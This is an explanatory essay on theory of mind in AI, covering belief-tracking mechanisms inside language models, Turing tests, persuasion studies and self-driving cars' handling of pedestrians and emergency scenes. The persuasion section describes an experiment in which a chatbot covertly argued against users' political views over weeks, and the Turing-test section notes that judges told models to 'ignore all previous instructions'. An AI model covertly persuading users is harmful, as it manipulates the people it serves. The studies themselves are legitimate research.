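Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested whether the word "thinks" was itself responsible. They measured the average difference in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's internal activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions, then added that difference while the model processed "goes to get" sentences from other stories. This shifted the model towards the old location, which raised its score when the character had missed the move and lowered it when he had seen it. Subtracting the difference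 had the opposite effect.

Another failure resembles one that Ullman found in GPT-3.5 when he asked about the person who had moved the cat. In one of the passages, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. Marta knows where the wine is, but when Rivière and colleagues asked where she thinks it is, OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage, and did so more when David wrongly believed the wine was still there. The model could identify who had moved the wine but not who had first put it in the garage. They conclude that exposure to language was not enough to give these particular models a robust ability to track beliefs, and they don't extend this conclusion to other models.

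### Markers that a model looks up later

Scores can't show what a model does between reading a story and answering. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers can interfere with this process by running the model on two stories, copying the numbers at one token and layer from one run into the other, and seeing how the answer changes. They can also block attention, so that some tokens receive no information from a chosen part of the text, much as You and colleagues hid one paragraph at a time.

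Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used both methods, mainly on Llama 3 70B. In their basic story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see the other's drink. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model seems to find the answer like this:

1. It gives each person, container and drink a marker for its place in the order. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
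2. It stores copies of the person's and container's markers with the drink they belong to, so "coffee" now carries the markers for Carla and the cup.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it brings copies of their markers to the end of the text and looks for the drink with matching ones. This gives it "second drink", but not yet the word.
4. It looks up the second drink and answers "coffee".

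The best evidence for this comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then copied the numbers at the last token from the model's run on that story into its run on the original. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied numbers apparently stood for "first drink", which is beer in the original story. After layer 56 the same swap produced "tea", so by then the model had already looked up the word.

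The model uses another marker when the story adds that Bob can observe what Carla does, which means he should know about the coffee. It stores one copy with that sentence and sends another to the question, and the two have to match. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing one copy had little effect, but replacing both changed the model's answer about Bob from "unknown" to the drink he had seen. Prakash and colleagues then blocked attention from the sentence about who can see whom to earlier sentences, to find out what the match retrieves. The results suggested that it retrieves the marker of the person being watched, though the researchers call this speculation.

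The same process appeared in models with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters, so it looks like a general method rather than a memorised story. But the task was easier than it sounds. The prompt told the model that people form beliefs only from what they do or observe, which is much of what a false-belief task is supposed to test. The characters in the basic stories also held no false beliefs; they knew some things and were ignorant of others. A smaller check on an existing set of false-belief stories gave similar results. None of the three models answered reliably when the stories had three people, three containers and statements about who could see whom.

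### Keeping what Anna believes apart from what is true

When someone holds a false belief, a model has to keep that belief separate from reality. Suppose Anna believes that a cup is blue, but it is really red. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for the point where models distinguish belief from reality, and found that the same small part of the internal activity controlled the answers about both. Swapping that part could change what the model said Anna believed, and it changed what the model said was true about 90% as effectively.

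The model separates belief from fact when it reaches the question. Steele and colleagues took the model's internal activity from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a different colour, such as a green hat. They copied a small part of that activity into a question about the cup that the model would normally have answered with "red". The model then answered "blue", which is what Anna believes, and never "green". So the copied part carried something like an instruction to answer with the belief instead of the fact, and carried no colour itself. Steele and colleagues call this a router. A different router selects the fact, and neither worked well in place of the other. When they removed the belief router from a 7-billion OLMo 2 model, its score on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

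Models also used the same store for beliefs they had to infer. If Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only Anna painting, then Carol should think it is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the answer changed in 99% of cases.

Results on questions about what one person thinks another believes are more tentative, because each comes from a single model. The nested belief went into the same store as an ordinary one but had its own router. The 7-billion Qwen model answered only 9% of these questions correctly before instruction training and 94% after it. Yet the earlier version scored about 99% when a prompt led it through the two steps. Instruction training may have taught the model when to use an ability it already had. That would fit the large effect of written reasoning on other nested questions.

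### Outdated photographs

This machinery need not be specific to minds. A painting, like a false belief, can represent a red flower as purple. Steele and Wen (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, report that models handle paintings, memories and hypothetical cases with the same kind of store and router as beliefs.

Sahin and colleagues tested the idea with a comparison that psychologists have used since 1990. In their belief story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In the photograph version, somebody photographs the truck before it moves. Alice's belief and the photograph become out of date in the same way, but only the belief involves a mind. The third version was Python code. One command makes an independent copy of a list, and the copy keeps its old contents when the list changes. Another command only gives the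 list a second name, so any change to the list appears under both names.

Researchers swapped the output of every attention head in Qwen2.5 14B, one at a time, and measured how much each swap changed the answer. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy still matched the current state of things. Later heads retrieved the old answer or the new one. The heads that mattered for beliefs largely also mattered for photographs (a correlation of 0.76) and for code (0.87).

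The overlapping heads might still do different jobs in each task, so the researchers tried using the signal from one task in another. The signal for an outdated photograph pushed the model towards Alice's old location slightly more strongly than the signal for an outdated belief did, and the signal from code had about 75% of the belief signal's effect. Swaps in other directions worked less well. On code, for instance, the belief signal had only 36% of the effect of code's own signal. The tasks share part of a mechanism, but each probably uses something else as well.

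### Do people have dedicated machinery?

Psychologists and neuroscientists have had a similar argument about people. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to closely matched ones about outdated photographs. Many researchers concluded that people have machinery dedicated to thinking about minds. But in 2011 Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta questioned whether the comparison measures theory of mind or working memory, and the psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that general processes, which she calls "submentalizing", can produce behaviour that looks like mindreading.

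If the standard reading is right, people and these models differ, because the models' heads responded to photographs as well as beliefs. There may be a second difference. According to research that Sahin and colleagues cite, activity in the brain region reflects what somebody believes, whether or not it is true. In the code task, at least, the output of the models' heads reflected whether a copy was outdated, not what it contained.

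I wouldn't put much weight on either contrast yet. A brain scan compares activity across a large region, while the experiments on models change single components and measure the effect on the answer. Sahin and colleagues were also looking for heads that respond to a mismatch, and they accept that the models might also have parts specific to beliefs.

### Whether general machinery counts

The definition of theory of mind doesn't require a separate mechanism. If a system can work out what Alice believes in many kinds of new situations, it seems odd to deny that it has this ability because it uses the same general machinery to reason about photographs. People presumably use their ordinary memory to follow what others know, and we still credit them with theory of mind.

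Unlike a photograph, a person has wishes and acts on them. Detecting that Alice's belief is out of date is enough to answer "Elm Avenue", but it doesn't explain why she would go there, which depends on her still wanting tacos. If theory of mind means a working model of how beliefs and wishes produce actions, as Muchovej and colleagues hold, then a mismatch detector is at most one component of it. The experiments on these mechanisms provide almost no evidence about how models handle wishes.

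A general detector would also need to be tied to the right person. A signal that something in the story is out of date could produce the correct answer about David and the wrong one about Marta, as happened with OLMo 2 13B. That explanation is a guess, since nobody has looked for this detector in that model, but it fits the scores. On the basic story about Bob and Carla, which depends on matching people to drinks, an instruction-trained OLMo 2 13B got 52% and Llama 3 70B got 95%. Sahin and colleagues propose testing stories in which two people hold different beliefs about the same thing, which seems the right experiment. If the signal were specific to each person, I'd see much less reason to say the model was only noticing mismatches.

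### What the internal studies leave open

Most of these experiments used models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, because the strongest commercial models don't give researchers access to their internal activity. The stories were a few sentences long and built from a handful of templates, so the experiments can't show why many models fail perturbed tasks. They may help explain errors on the nested questions in HOPTOM, where models often gave the correct answer to a shallower question than the one asked. A model that looked up the wrong marker would make that kind of error, but these studies didn't test such deeply nested questions. The models also had to answer immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first can record who knows what in words, and may depend less on its internal markers.

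It is also unclear when the mechanisms for tracking beliefs form. *Mechanist* (2026) reports that in a small Pythia model, the attention heads that matter for one kind of belief question developed during pretraining, as the model became able to answer such questions. This suggests that the heads come at least partly from learning to predict text.

People with a theory of mind wrote the text that these models learn from. An author who writes that a man went to the cupboard, not knowing that his wife had moved the chocolate, has already worked out what the man believes. A model that learns to continue such sentences is learning from people's conclusions about minds. Its success therefore doesn't show that a learner could come to track beliefs from records of behaviour alone, such as thousands of hours of silent film.

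Children also grow up among people who talk about what others think, so training models on text that contains such talk doesn't make comparing them with children unfair. But it limits what we can learn from models about how the ability first arose, because the first people to talk about beliefs can't have learned about them that way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training a model on text without the standard false-belief stories. That would show how much the models' ability depends on those stories, although the remaining text would still be full of people explaining one another's behavior.

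## Experiments in open-ended conversation

Whoever writes a test story decides what matters in it, and the model only has to answer. In a live conversation, the other person can change the subject, misunderstand, get bored or try to trick the model. Experiments with live conversation therefore come closer to testing what Landgrebe and Smith said no program could do. They are also harder to interpret, because a conversation can go well for reasons that have little to do with whether the model understands the other person.

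### Passing for a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to seem human, and then says which is which. In tests of older language models, judges picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these games with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The judge had both conversations open side by side for up to five minutes, long enough for about eight messages. The machine was either a language model or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Some of the models received only basic instructions to convince the judge that they were human, along with recent news and other facts that the human players would know. Others also received a persona, a young introvert who knows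 internet culture and uses slang.

These are the percentages of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. A figure of 50% would mean judges couldn't tell the two apart.

| Machine | Undergraduate judges | Online judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
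| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine that seemed exactly as human as a real person should score about 50%, so a score of 73% needs explaining. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave. Some of those who chose ELIZA as the human said they didn't think an AI would be so rude. A machine can therefore win partly by differing from what judges expect of an AI.

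The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they were mostly not trying to test anyone's grasp of other minds. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, probably because the models' training data is full of descriptions of them. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, though few tried this. Strangers who chat for five minutes also have no friends in common, so questions about who knows what about whom rarely come up.

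The persona is more relevant to theory of mind than the headline score is. To seem human to a judge, a player has to work out what the judge expects a human to be like. Jones and Bergen did much of that work for the models, choosing this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. Similarly, the models tested on the story of Mary and the mouldy crisps could take her ignorance into account but often had to be told that it mattered. The comparison with people is a little unfair, though, because the human players only had to be themselves, and a person asked to pass as someone else, such as a nurse, would also want advice.

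Jones and Bergen also ran 396 games that lasted 15 minutes instead of five. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, Llama in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Similar judges had picked Llama in 65% of its five-minute games. The drop may mean that extra time helps judges, but a difference of that size could be chance. They tested GPT-5 only with the persona, so these games don't show whether newer models still need to be told how to seem human.

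*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges got 17 of 36 final verdicts right and 16 wrong, and couldn't decide in the other three. With so few games, the test could have missed a modest ability to tell the AI from a human.

Nobody seems to have published a test with expert judges yet. Jones and Bergen's judges were no more accurate if they knew about language models or often used chatbots, but specialists might still do better. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct answers, letting them practise with feedback, and running conversations for an hour or more. An expert could, for example, include an altered false-belief story in the chat, which few of these judges would have thought to do.

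### Out-arguing the debaters

Persuasion might seem to require more understanding than small talk, because the persuader has to change what another person thinks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much further participants moved towards the persuader's side than people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

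| Persuader | Shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, average of the two studies with debaters | 13.9 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To give them the best chance, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of preparation, and offered bonuses for changing people's minds. Forty-three returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could look up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

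Hackenburg and colleagues then asked a fundraising firm's canvassers to compete with Claude Opus 4.6 at raising real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the firm had previously raised money for. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6p and talking to Claude raised it by 21.3p. The canvassers had years of practice, but they had to type and couldn't use their voices and faces as they normally would, so the result may not apply to doorstep fundraising.

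Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the opinions of participants who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Whether persuading requires a model of the listener

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Making more claims therefore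 seems to have helped whether or not they were true.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. One is that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular listener. If so, making many claims can substitute for theory of mind. A system that can make 37 claims doesn't need to guess which of them will matter to the listener, as someone with time for only a few would.

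The debaters may have chosen their points better. Judging by the increase the researchers report, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as the restricted AI, which made twelve. But each additional claim also seems to add less, and once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between people and AI was too small to be sure of. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, so paying closer attention to the listener apparently didn't help people much on these topics either.

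This substitute works less well in other kinds of persuasion. In the MindGames task, people did better than o1-preview when they first had to find out what the target knew and wanted. Getting Leo to keep quiet about Dana's party would be similar, because facts about surprise parties won't help unless one of them corrects his belief that she knows. The AI's victory over the debaters is strong evidence that language models can change people's opinions better than experts can, at least by text, but weak evidence that the models understand the people they are talking to.

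### Eight weeks of hints

Covert persuasion should depend more on tact, because the persuader has to wait until the subject comes up naturally and avoid arousing suspicion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and had 3,160 people use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the topic fitted. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

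The open conversation changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of hints, which changed them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no version of the question, that was equivalent to a change of 21 percentage points from the conversation and 1 from the hints.

The chatbot had little effect mainly because it had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Even for people who did receive an argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hints contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

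An earlier trial on the same platform shows how much the circumstances of the conversation mattered. When the researchers paid users to discuss social media, similar instructions to present it positively produced a shift of 0.168 standard deviations, some of which remained three weeks later.

The small effect therefore does little to show whether the chatbot was tactless. A person who could mention basic income only in passing, and only when somebody else raised a related subject, might not have done any better, and the experiment did not include human persuaders for comparison. The chatbot also had help with tact from a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which checked whether each mention seemed natural, and from the platform, which removed a closing paragraph if the mention in it seemed forced. Even so, users were slightly more likely than the comparison group to say that the chatbot was biased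 or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In the persuasion experiments, the AI knew its goal from the start, but an assistant usually has to find out what the other person wants, and people often don't say it all at once. Someone might ask for a dinner recipe, add in the next message that it is for eight people, and later mention that one of them can't eat nuts.

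In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing tests into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Models did much worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, by roughly 30% according to *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). The models' results also became very inconsistent. Once a model had made a mistake, it tended not to recover.

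The failure to recover is more worrying than the errors, because people often clear up misunderstandings as they go. But they usually do so with the other person's help, and *Intent Mismatch* points out that the simulated users were passive and let the model's wrong assumptions stand. Most real users would object if a model planned dinner for two after they had said eight. A human assistant with such a passive client would presumably make more mistakes too.

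The same paper reports that rewriting the user's input before the model answered recovered much of the lost accuracy across a variety of models. This suggests that the models could do the tasks, and that much of the difficulty was working out what the user wanted from several incomplete messages. Similarly, in Ackerman's game, models that often acted wrongly when given a story nearly always acted correctly when given a list of what each player believed.

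### Asking instead of guessing

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied how speakers build common ground, such as by asking what the other person meant or following up on what they said. Mental health supporters, for example, may spend several turns asking questions before they offer any advice. The researchers had models continue conversations of this kind and compared the results with what people had said at the same point. The models made fewer of these moves than people did, and often made them at points where people had not.

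A model that doesn't ask has to assume, and Laban and colleagues found that models struggle to recover from a wrong assumption made early in a conversation. The usual training may encourage models to assume instead of asking, because a rater who compares two finished replies can easily prefer the one that gives an answer over the one that asks a question, even if the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. Interaction theory also predicts this kind of weakness in a learner that has mostly watched other people's conversations. The theory is harder to reconcile with the Turing tests, where models conversed well enough to fool the person they were talking to.

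It isn't clear how much of either weakness remains. Researchers were still studying how models get lost in conversation in February 2026, when *Intent Mismatch* appeared. But the models in the original experiments are out of date, and a model that reasons before it answers could put the pieces of a request together. The weakness in asking questions is harder to judge because the evidence is older, and developers could reduce it by telling a model to ask more. It is harder to get a model to judge when a question is worth the interruption, because an assistant that checks every detail is nearly as tiresome as one that never checks.

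### Children who ask ChatGPT about people

Some questions about people can't be answered well without first asking for more information. If a child wants to know why somebody keeps staring in silence, the answer depends on who is staring and what happened beforehand. That was one of 21 questions in a study by Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University, published in September 2026 in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes how, for each question, 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds chose to ask either a parent in a nearby room or ChatGPT, which answered aloud, and got a reply only from the one they chose.

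The questions were about facts, the child's own life, or other people. The scores below run from −7, always choosing the parent, to +7, always choosing ChatGPT:

| Questions about | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Other people | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| The child's own life | −2.60 | −4.26 |

A score of 2.8 would mean choosing ChatGPT for about five questions in seven. The children treated questions about other people much like questions about the distance to the moon. One child said that the AI knew more about everything, but "my mom knows more about me."

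The study measured which source children preferred, not which gave better answers, so a preference for ChatGPT is no evidence that it understands people better than parents do. Novelty may also have influenced the children's choices, since they had just spent about five minutes chatting with ChatGPT, and they weren't asked for their reasons. Most of them (82%) said that ChatGPT could make mistakes.

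The researchers had also told ChatGPT not to ask follow-up questions, while parents could answer as they normally would. This kept the sessions simple, but ChatGPT couldn't find out who had been looking at the child, which a parent might already know.

### Knowing when to speak

Typed games hardly test timing. In Jones and Bergen's game, each player could send only one message at a time, and the software delayed the models' replies according to the length of the messages, so the models never had to judge when to speak.

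Machines are much easier to identify in speech. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold a spoken conversation, along with some programs that only turn text into speech. Judges thought real speakers were human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. They thought GPT-4o was human 26% and 23% of the time, and none of the eleven systems exceeded 38% in either language. Longer dialogues didn't make a significant difference.

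Timing is only one possible reason for this, since a flat voice, an odd accent or an over-polite sentence can also reveal a machine. A single verdict of "human" or "machine" doesn't show which of these the judge noticed. The systems included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the newest, so the size of the gap may have changed. But it was still very large in early 2026, well after models had begun to pass the typed test, so success in the typed test is a poor guide to performance in speech.

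Group conversations are harder still, because a remark may be meant for someone else, and several people may be about to answer it. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that language models can generate realistic discussions among several users. But a model that writes every part never has to wait for anyone or decide whether to leave a question for someone who knows more. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) proposes a Turing test that mixes several people with several AI systems. This would be closer to an ordinary group conversation, but it would still be in text, where nobody can start speaking at the same moment as someone else, notice, and give way.

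## What self-driving cars show about reading people

Two drivers who reach a narrow gap at the same moment usually settle who goes first within a couple of seconds, without speaking. Most of the public evidence on how well self-driving cars handle such encounters comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary whose driverless cars carry passengers in several American cities.

### Forecasting paths

A self-driving car deals with other people mainly by forecasting where they will go. The forecasting network takes a map of the street and each road user's recent positions, speed and heading, and produces several possible paths, each with a probability. A planner then chooses a route and speed that keep the car clear of the likely paths.

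Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, published a version of this task with more than 100,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each. From about one second of movement, a forecaster has to predict the next eight, and it may offer up to six paths for each road user. One of the scores is the smallest average error among those paths:

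minADE = minₖ (1/T) × [d(k, 1) + … + d(k, T)]

Here d(k, t) is the distance between path k and the person's actual position at time step t. Only the best of the six guesses counts, so a forecaster can do well by spreading its guesses across the possible paths. Other scores on the same data also reward the forecaster for giving the right path a high probability, but none of the scores depends on why the person moved.

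Forecasting each road user separately goes wrong when they are reacting to each other. If the two drivers at the narrow gap are equally likely to go first, separate forecasts give each a 50% chance of going. Multiplying those together implies a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait. But one driver nearly always goes while the other waits, so a better forecast covers the pair jointly and gives each driver about a 50% chance of going first. A network can learn this from recordings without representing what either driver expects.

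The car's own movements also affect what other people do. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network to forecast one driver's path given another's future path. A planner can use forecasts like these to compare how people are likely to respond if the car goes and if it waits. A machine that doesn't allow for people making room may not move at all in a crowd, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called the "freezing robot" problem in 2010.

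Conditional forecasts are the closest this method comes to theory of mind. They capture what happens when one driver sees another hesitate, but only as a regularity in how cars move. If two different states of mind can produce the same movement, forecasting does not require distinguishing them until they lead to different movements.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb 40 metres ahead of a self-driving car, facing the road. She may be waiting for the car to pass, waiting for a friend, or just standing there.

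| Why she is standing there | If the car keeps going | If the car stops for her |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to cross after the car has passed | She stays until it has gone by | She crosses once she is sure that it has stopped for her |
| She is waiting for a friend | She stays | She stays, and perhaps waves the car on |
| No particular reason | She stays | She stays or wanders off |

If the car keeps going, all three women do the same thing, so the planner doesn't need to distinguish between them. The main danger is that the woman steps out without looking, and the car can guard against that by slowing down. Under hard braking on a dry road, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 3 metres from 15 mph, not counting reaction time. Driving the 40 metres at the lower speed makes the car much safer whatever she is thinking, and takes less than two and a half seconds longer.

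Caution doesn't settle who goes first, though. If the car stops for a woman who is waiting for a friend, it may stay there until something else changes. If it slows down and she takes that as an offer, it has to let her go. A human driver would look for more clues, such as whether she is watching the traffic or looking along the pavement. If a friend across the road beckons, she is more likely to step out, even before she moves.

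A forecaster can learn from clues like these only if its input includes them. Public data sets have often reduced each person to a box with a position and a heading, leaving out where the person is looking and what their hands are doing. Companies' own systems can use more detail, and Waymo has published work on estimating pedestrians' posture.

Some researchers have tried to estimate pedestrians' intentions directly. For *PIE* (2019), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues showed people footage from a moving car and asked whether a pedestrian wanted to cross. A network trained on the answers matched people's judgements 79% of the time, and combining its estimates with the pedestrians' movements improved forecasts of where they would go. Estimating what somebody wants therefore helps even when the goal is only to predict their path. The network learned this from human observers, much as a language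 model learns from authors who explain their characters, and the researchers didn't check the observers' judgements with the pedestrians.

### How people settle it among themselves

In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between drivers and pedestrians at six places in three European countries. People rarely honked, flashed their lights or waved.

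Eye contact also seems to matter less than people believe. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues found that, in typical light, over 90% of people could not tell at 15 metres where a driver was looking, and could not see the driver at all at 30 metres. Most pedestrians who cross in front of an approaching car have to decide before the car is that close, so they must be judging by how it moves.

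This makes the task easier for a machine, because its software forecasts movement. But people also read the machine's movements. A human driver who means to give way often slows early, while one who doesn't keeps a steady speed, so a self-driving car that slows because its forecast is uncertain looks just like one that is giving way.

In *The Halting Problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) closely analysed videos that people had uploaded of Waymo's cars and Tesla's driver-assistance system. The vehicles sometimes failed to give way, and sometimes failed to go when others gave way to them. In one case Brown has described, a self-driving car slowed as it approached a family of four at the kerb of a residential street. The parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them and stayed for 11 seconds. When the family finally started to cross, it moved off. They had to jump back, and the passenger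 apologised to them for the car.

The car apparently treated the family as an obstacle whose path was uncertain, and didn't recognize that they were offering to let it go first. When it didn't go, they reasonably concluded that it was waiting for them. A driver who had followed this would have known that the family now believed the driver intended to wait, and so expected to go first themselves.

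The study shows how a car can avoid hitting anyone and still fail at the exchange with another road user. Its videos can't show how often this happens, because people are more likely to upload an awkward encounter than an uneventful one. The software has also changed a great deal since they were recorded, and two human drivers can spend a while waving each other on too.

### Telling whether two people are together

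*Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* (2025), by Garcia, McMahon and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, tested an earlier step, seeing what people are doing with each other. Participants watched three-second videos of people interacting, doing things side by side or acting independently, and rated features such as whether the people were communicating. Leyla Isik, who led the work, gave the example of a self-driving car, which should be able to tell two people having a conversation from two people about to cross the road.

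The researchers ran the same clips through more than 350 AI models. They fitted a simple formula that converted each model's internal activity into the average human ratings, then tested the formula on other clips. For many of the vision models, the formula predicted ratings of the physical scene about as well as the data allowed, but it did much worse on what people were doing and whether they were interacting. Language models given a written caption of each clip did better on these social ratings than models given the images or the video.

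The captions gave the language models a large advantage, because a person had already watched the clip and decided what was worth describing. The result still shows that much of the difficulty lies in turning moving images into a description of a social event. This fits the results on written tests, where models did worst on questions about what a person could see from where they stood.

The implications for driving are less clear. The study used general-purpose models, and a network trained on years of traffic may have learned the differences that matter at a kerb. A simple formula can also miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the newest ones, which handle video and text together, may have closed some of the gap.

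### Hand signals in Austin

Self-driving cars have had persistent trouble with people directing traffic by hand. Police in Austin, Texas, told the city council in April 2026 that they had noticed the problem in July 2023, according to the Austin Chronicle. Lieutenant William White said the cars were complying more with traffic signals than with officers.

The council was reviewing the night of 1 March, when a shooting in the city centre killed four people, including the gunman, and injured 15. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. City officials said this didn't affect patient care. A few minutes later, four or five more Waymos stood in a line at a junction while ambulances queued behind them. Police and firefighters spent several minutes waving at the cars to drive on, while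 the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved after somebody contacted the company's remote staff.

Responding correctly would have taken a fair amount of social understanding. A driver has to recognise that the person in the road has authority over traffic, that the gesture is meant for this car and not the one behind, and that it overrides the light. Understanding the gesture's purpose also helps, because a driver who realises that the firefighter is making room for an ambulance can pull into a driveway or mount the pavement without waiting for a specific signal to do so.

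Machines can learn the standard gestures. In 2019 Waymo published a video of one of its cars following a police officer's signals at a junction where the traffic lights had failed. Improvised directions are harder because they vary so much and often require a driver to do something normally against the rules.

The cause of the failure on 1 March isn't public, though Waymo gave the city what it called a detailed and confidential account. The cars stayed still through several changes of the traffic light, so they weren't just obeying the light instead of the officers. They may have misread the officers' gestures, or recognised them but stayed still because people were standing in the road, or been waiting for advice.

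Mistakes in other emergencies look less like failures to read people. In October 2025 a Waymo drove into the scene of a fire in Austin, reversed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water. To avoid that, a driver needs to know what a fire hose is but doesn't need to understand the firefighters.

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, wrote to all developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). A car could recognise most of the things on that list without considering anybody's intentions. NHTSA also rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare "edge cases", a term a company might use for a shift away from the training distribution. The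 letter gives no count of incidents. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*, the agency had not opened a formal safety investigation, though it often does for similar concerns.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The rule is fixed and the signals are conspicuous, so a self-driving car's failure to stop looks like a problem with perception or rules, but Waymo explains it differently.

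Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or slowed for school buses but then set off again too early. The software included a feature to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A version that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted "the intended behavior of other agents". After that change, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

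The car had seen the bus and begun to follow the rule, but a wrong forecast of what the bus would do next overrode the rule. A human driver would be unlikely to make this mistake, because the stop arm shows that the bus driver means to stay and wants other drivers to wait. Waymo's new software stopped the feature from taking precedence over waiting for the bus. This fix didn't require the car to understand the bus driver's intentions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

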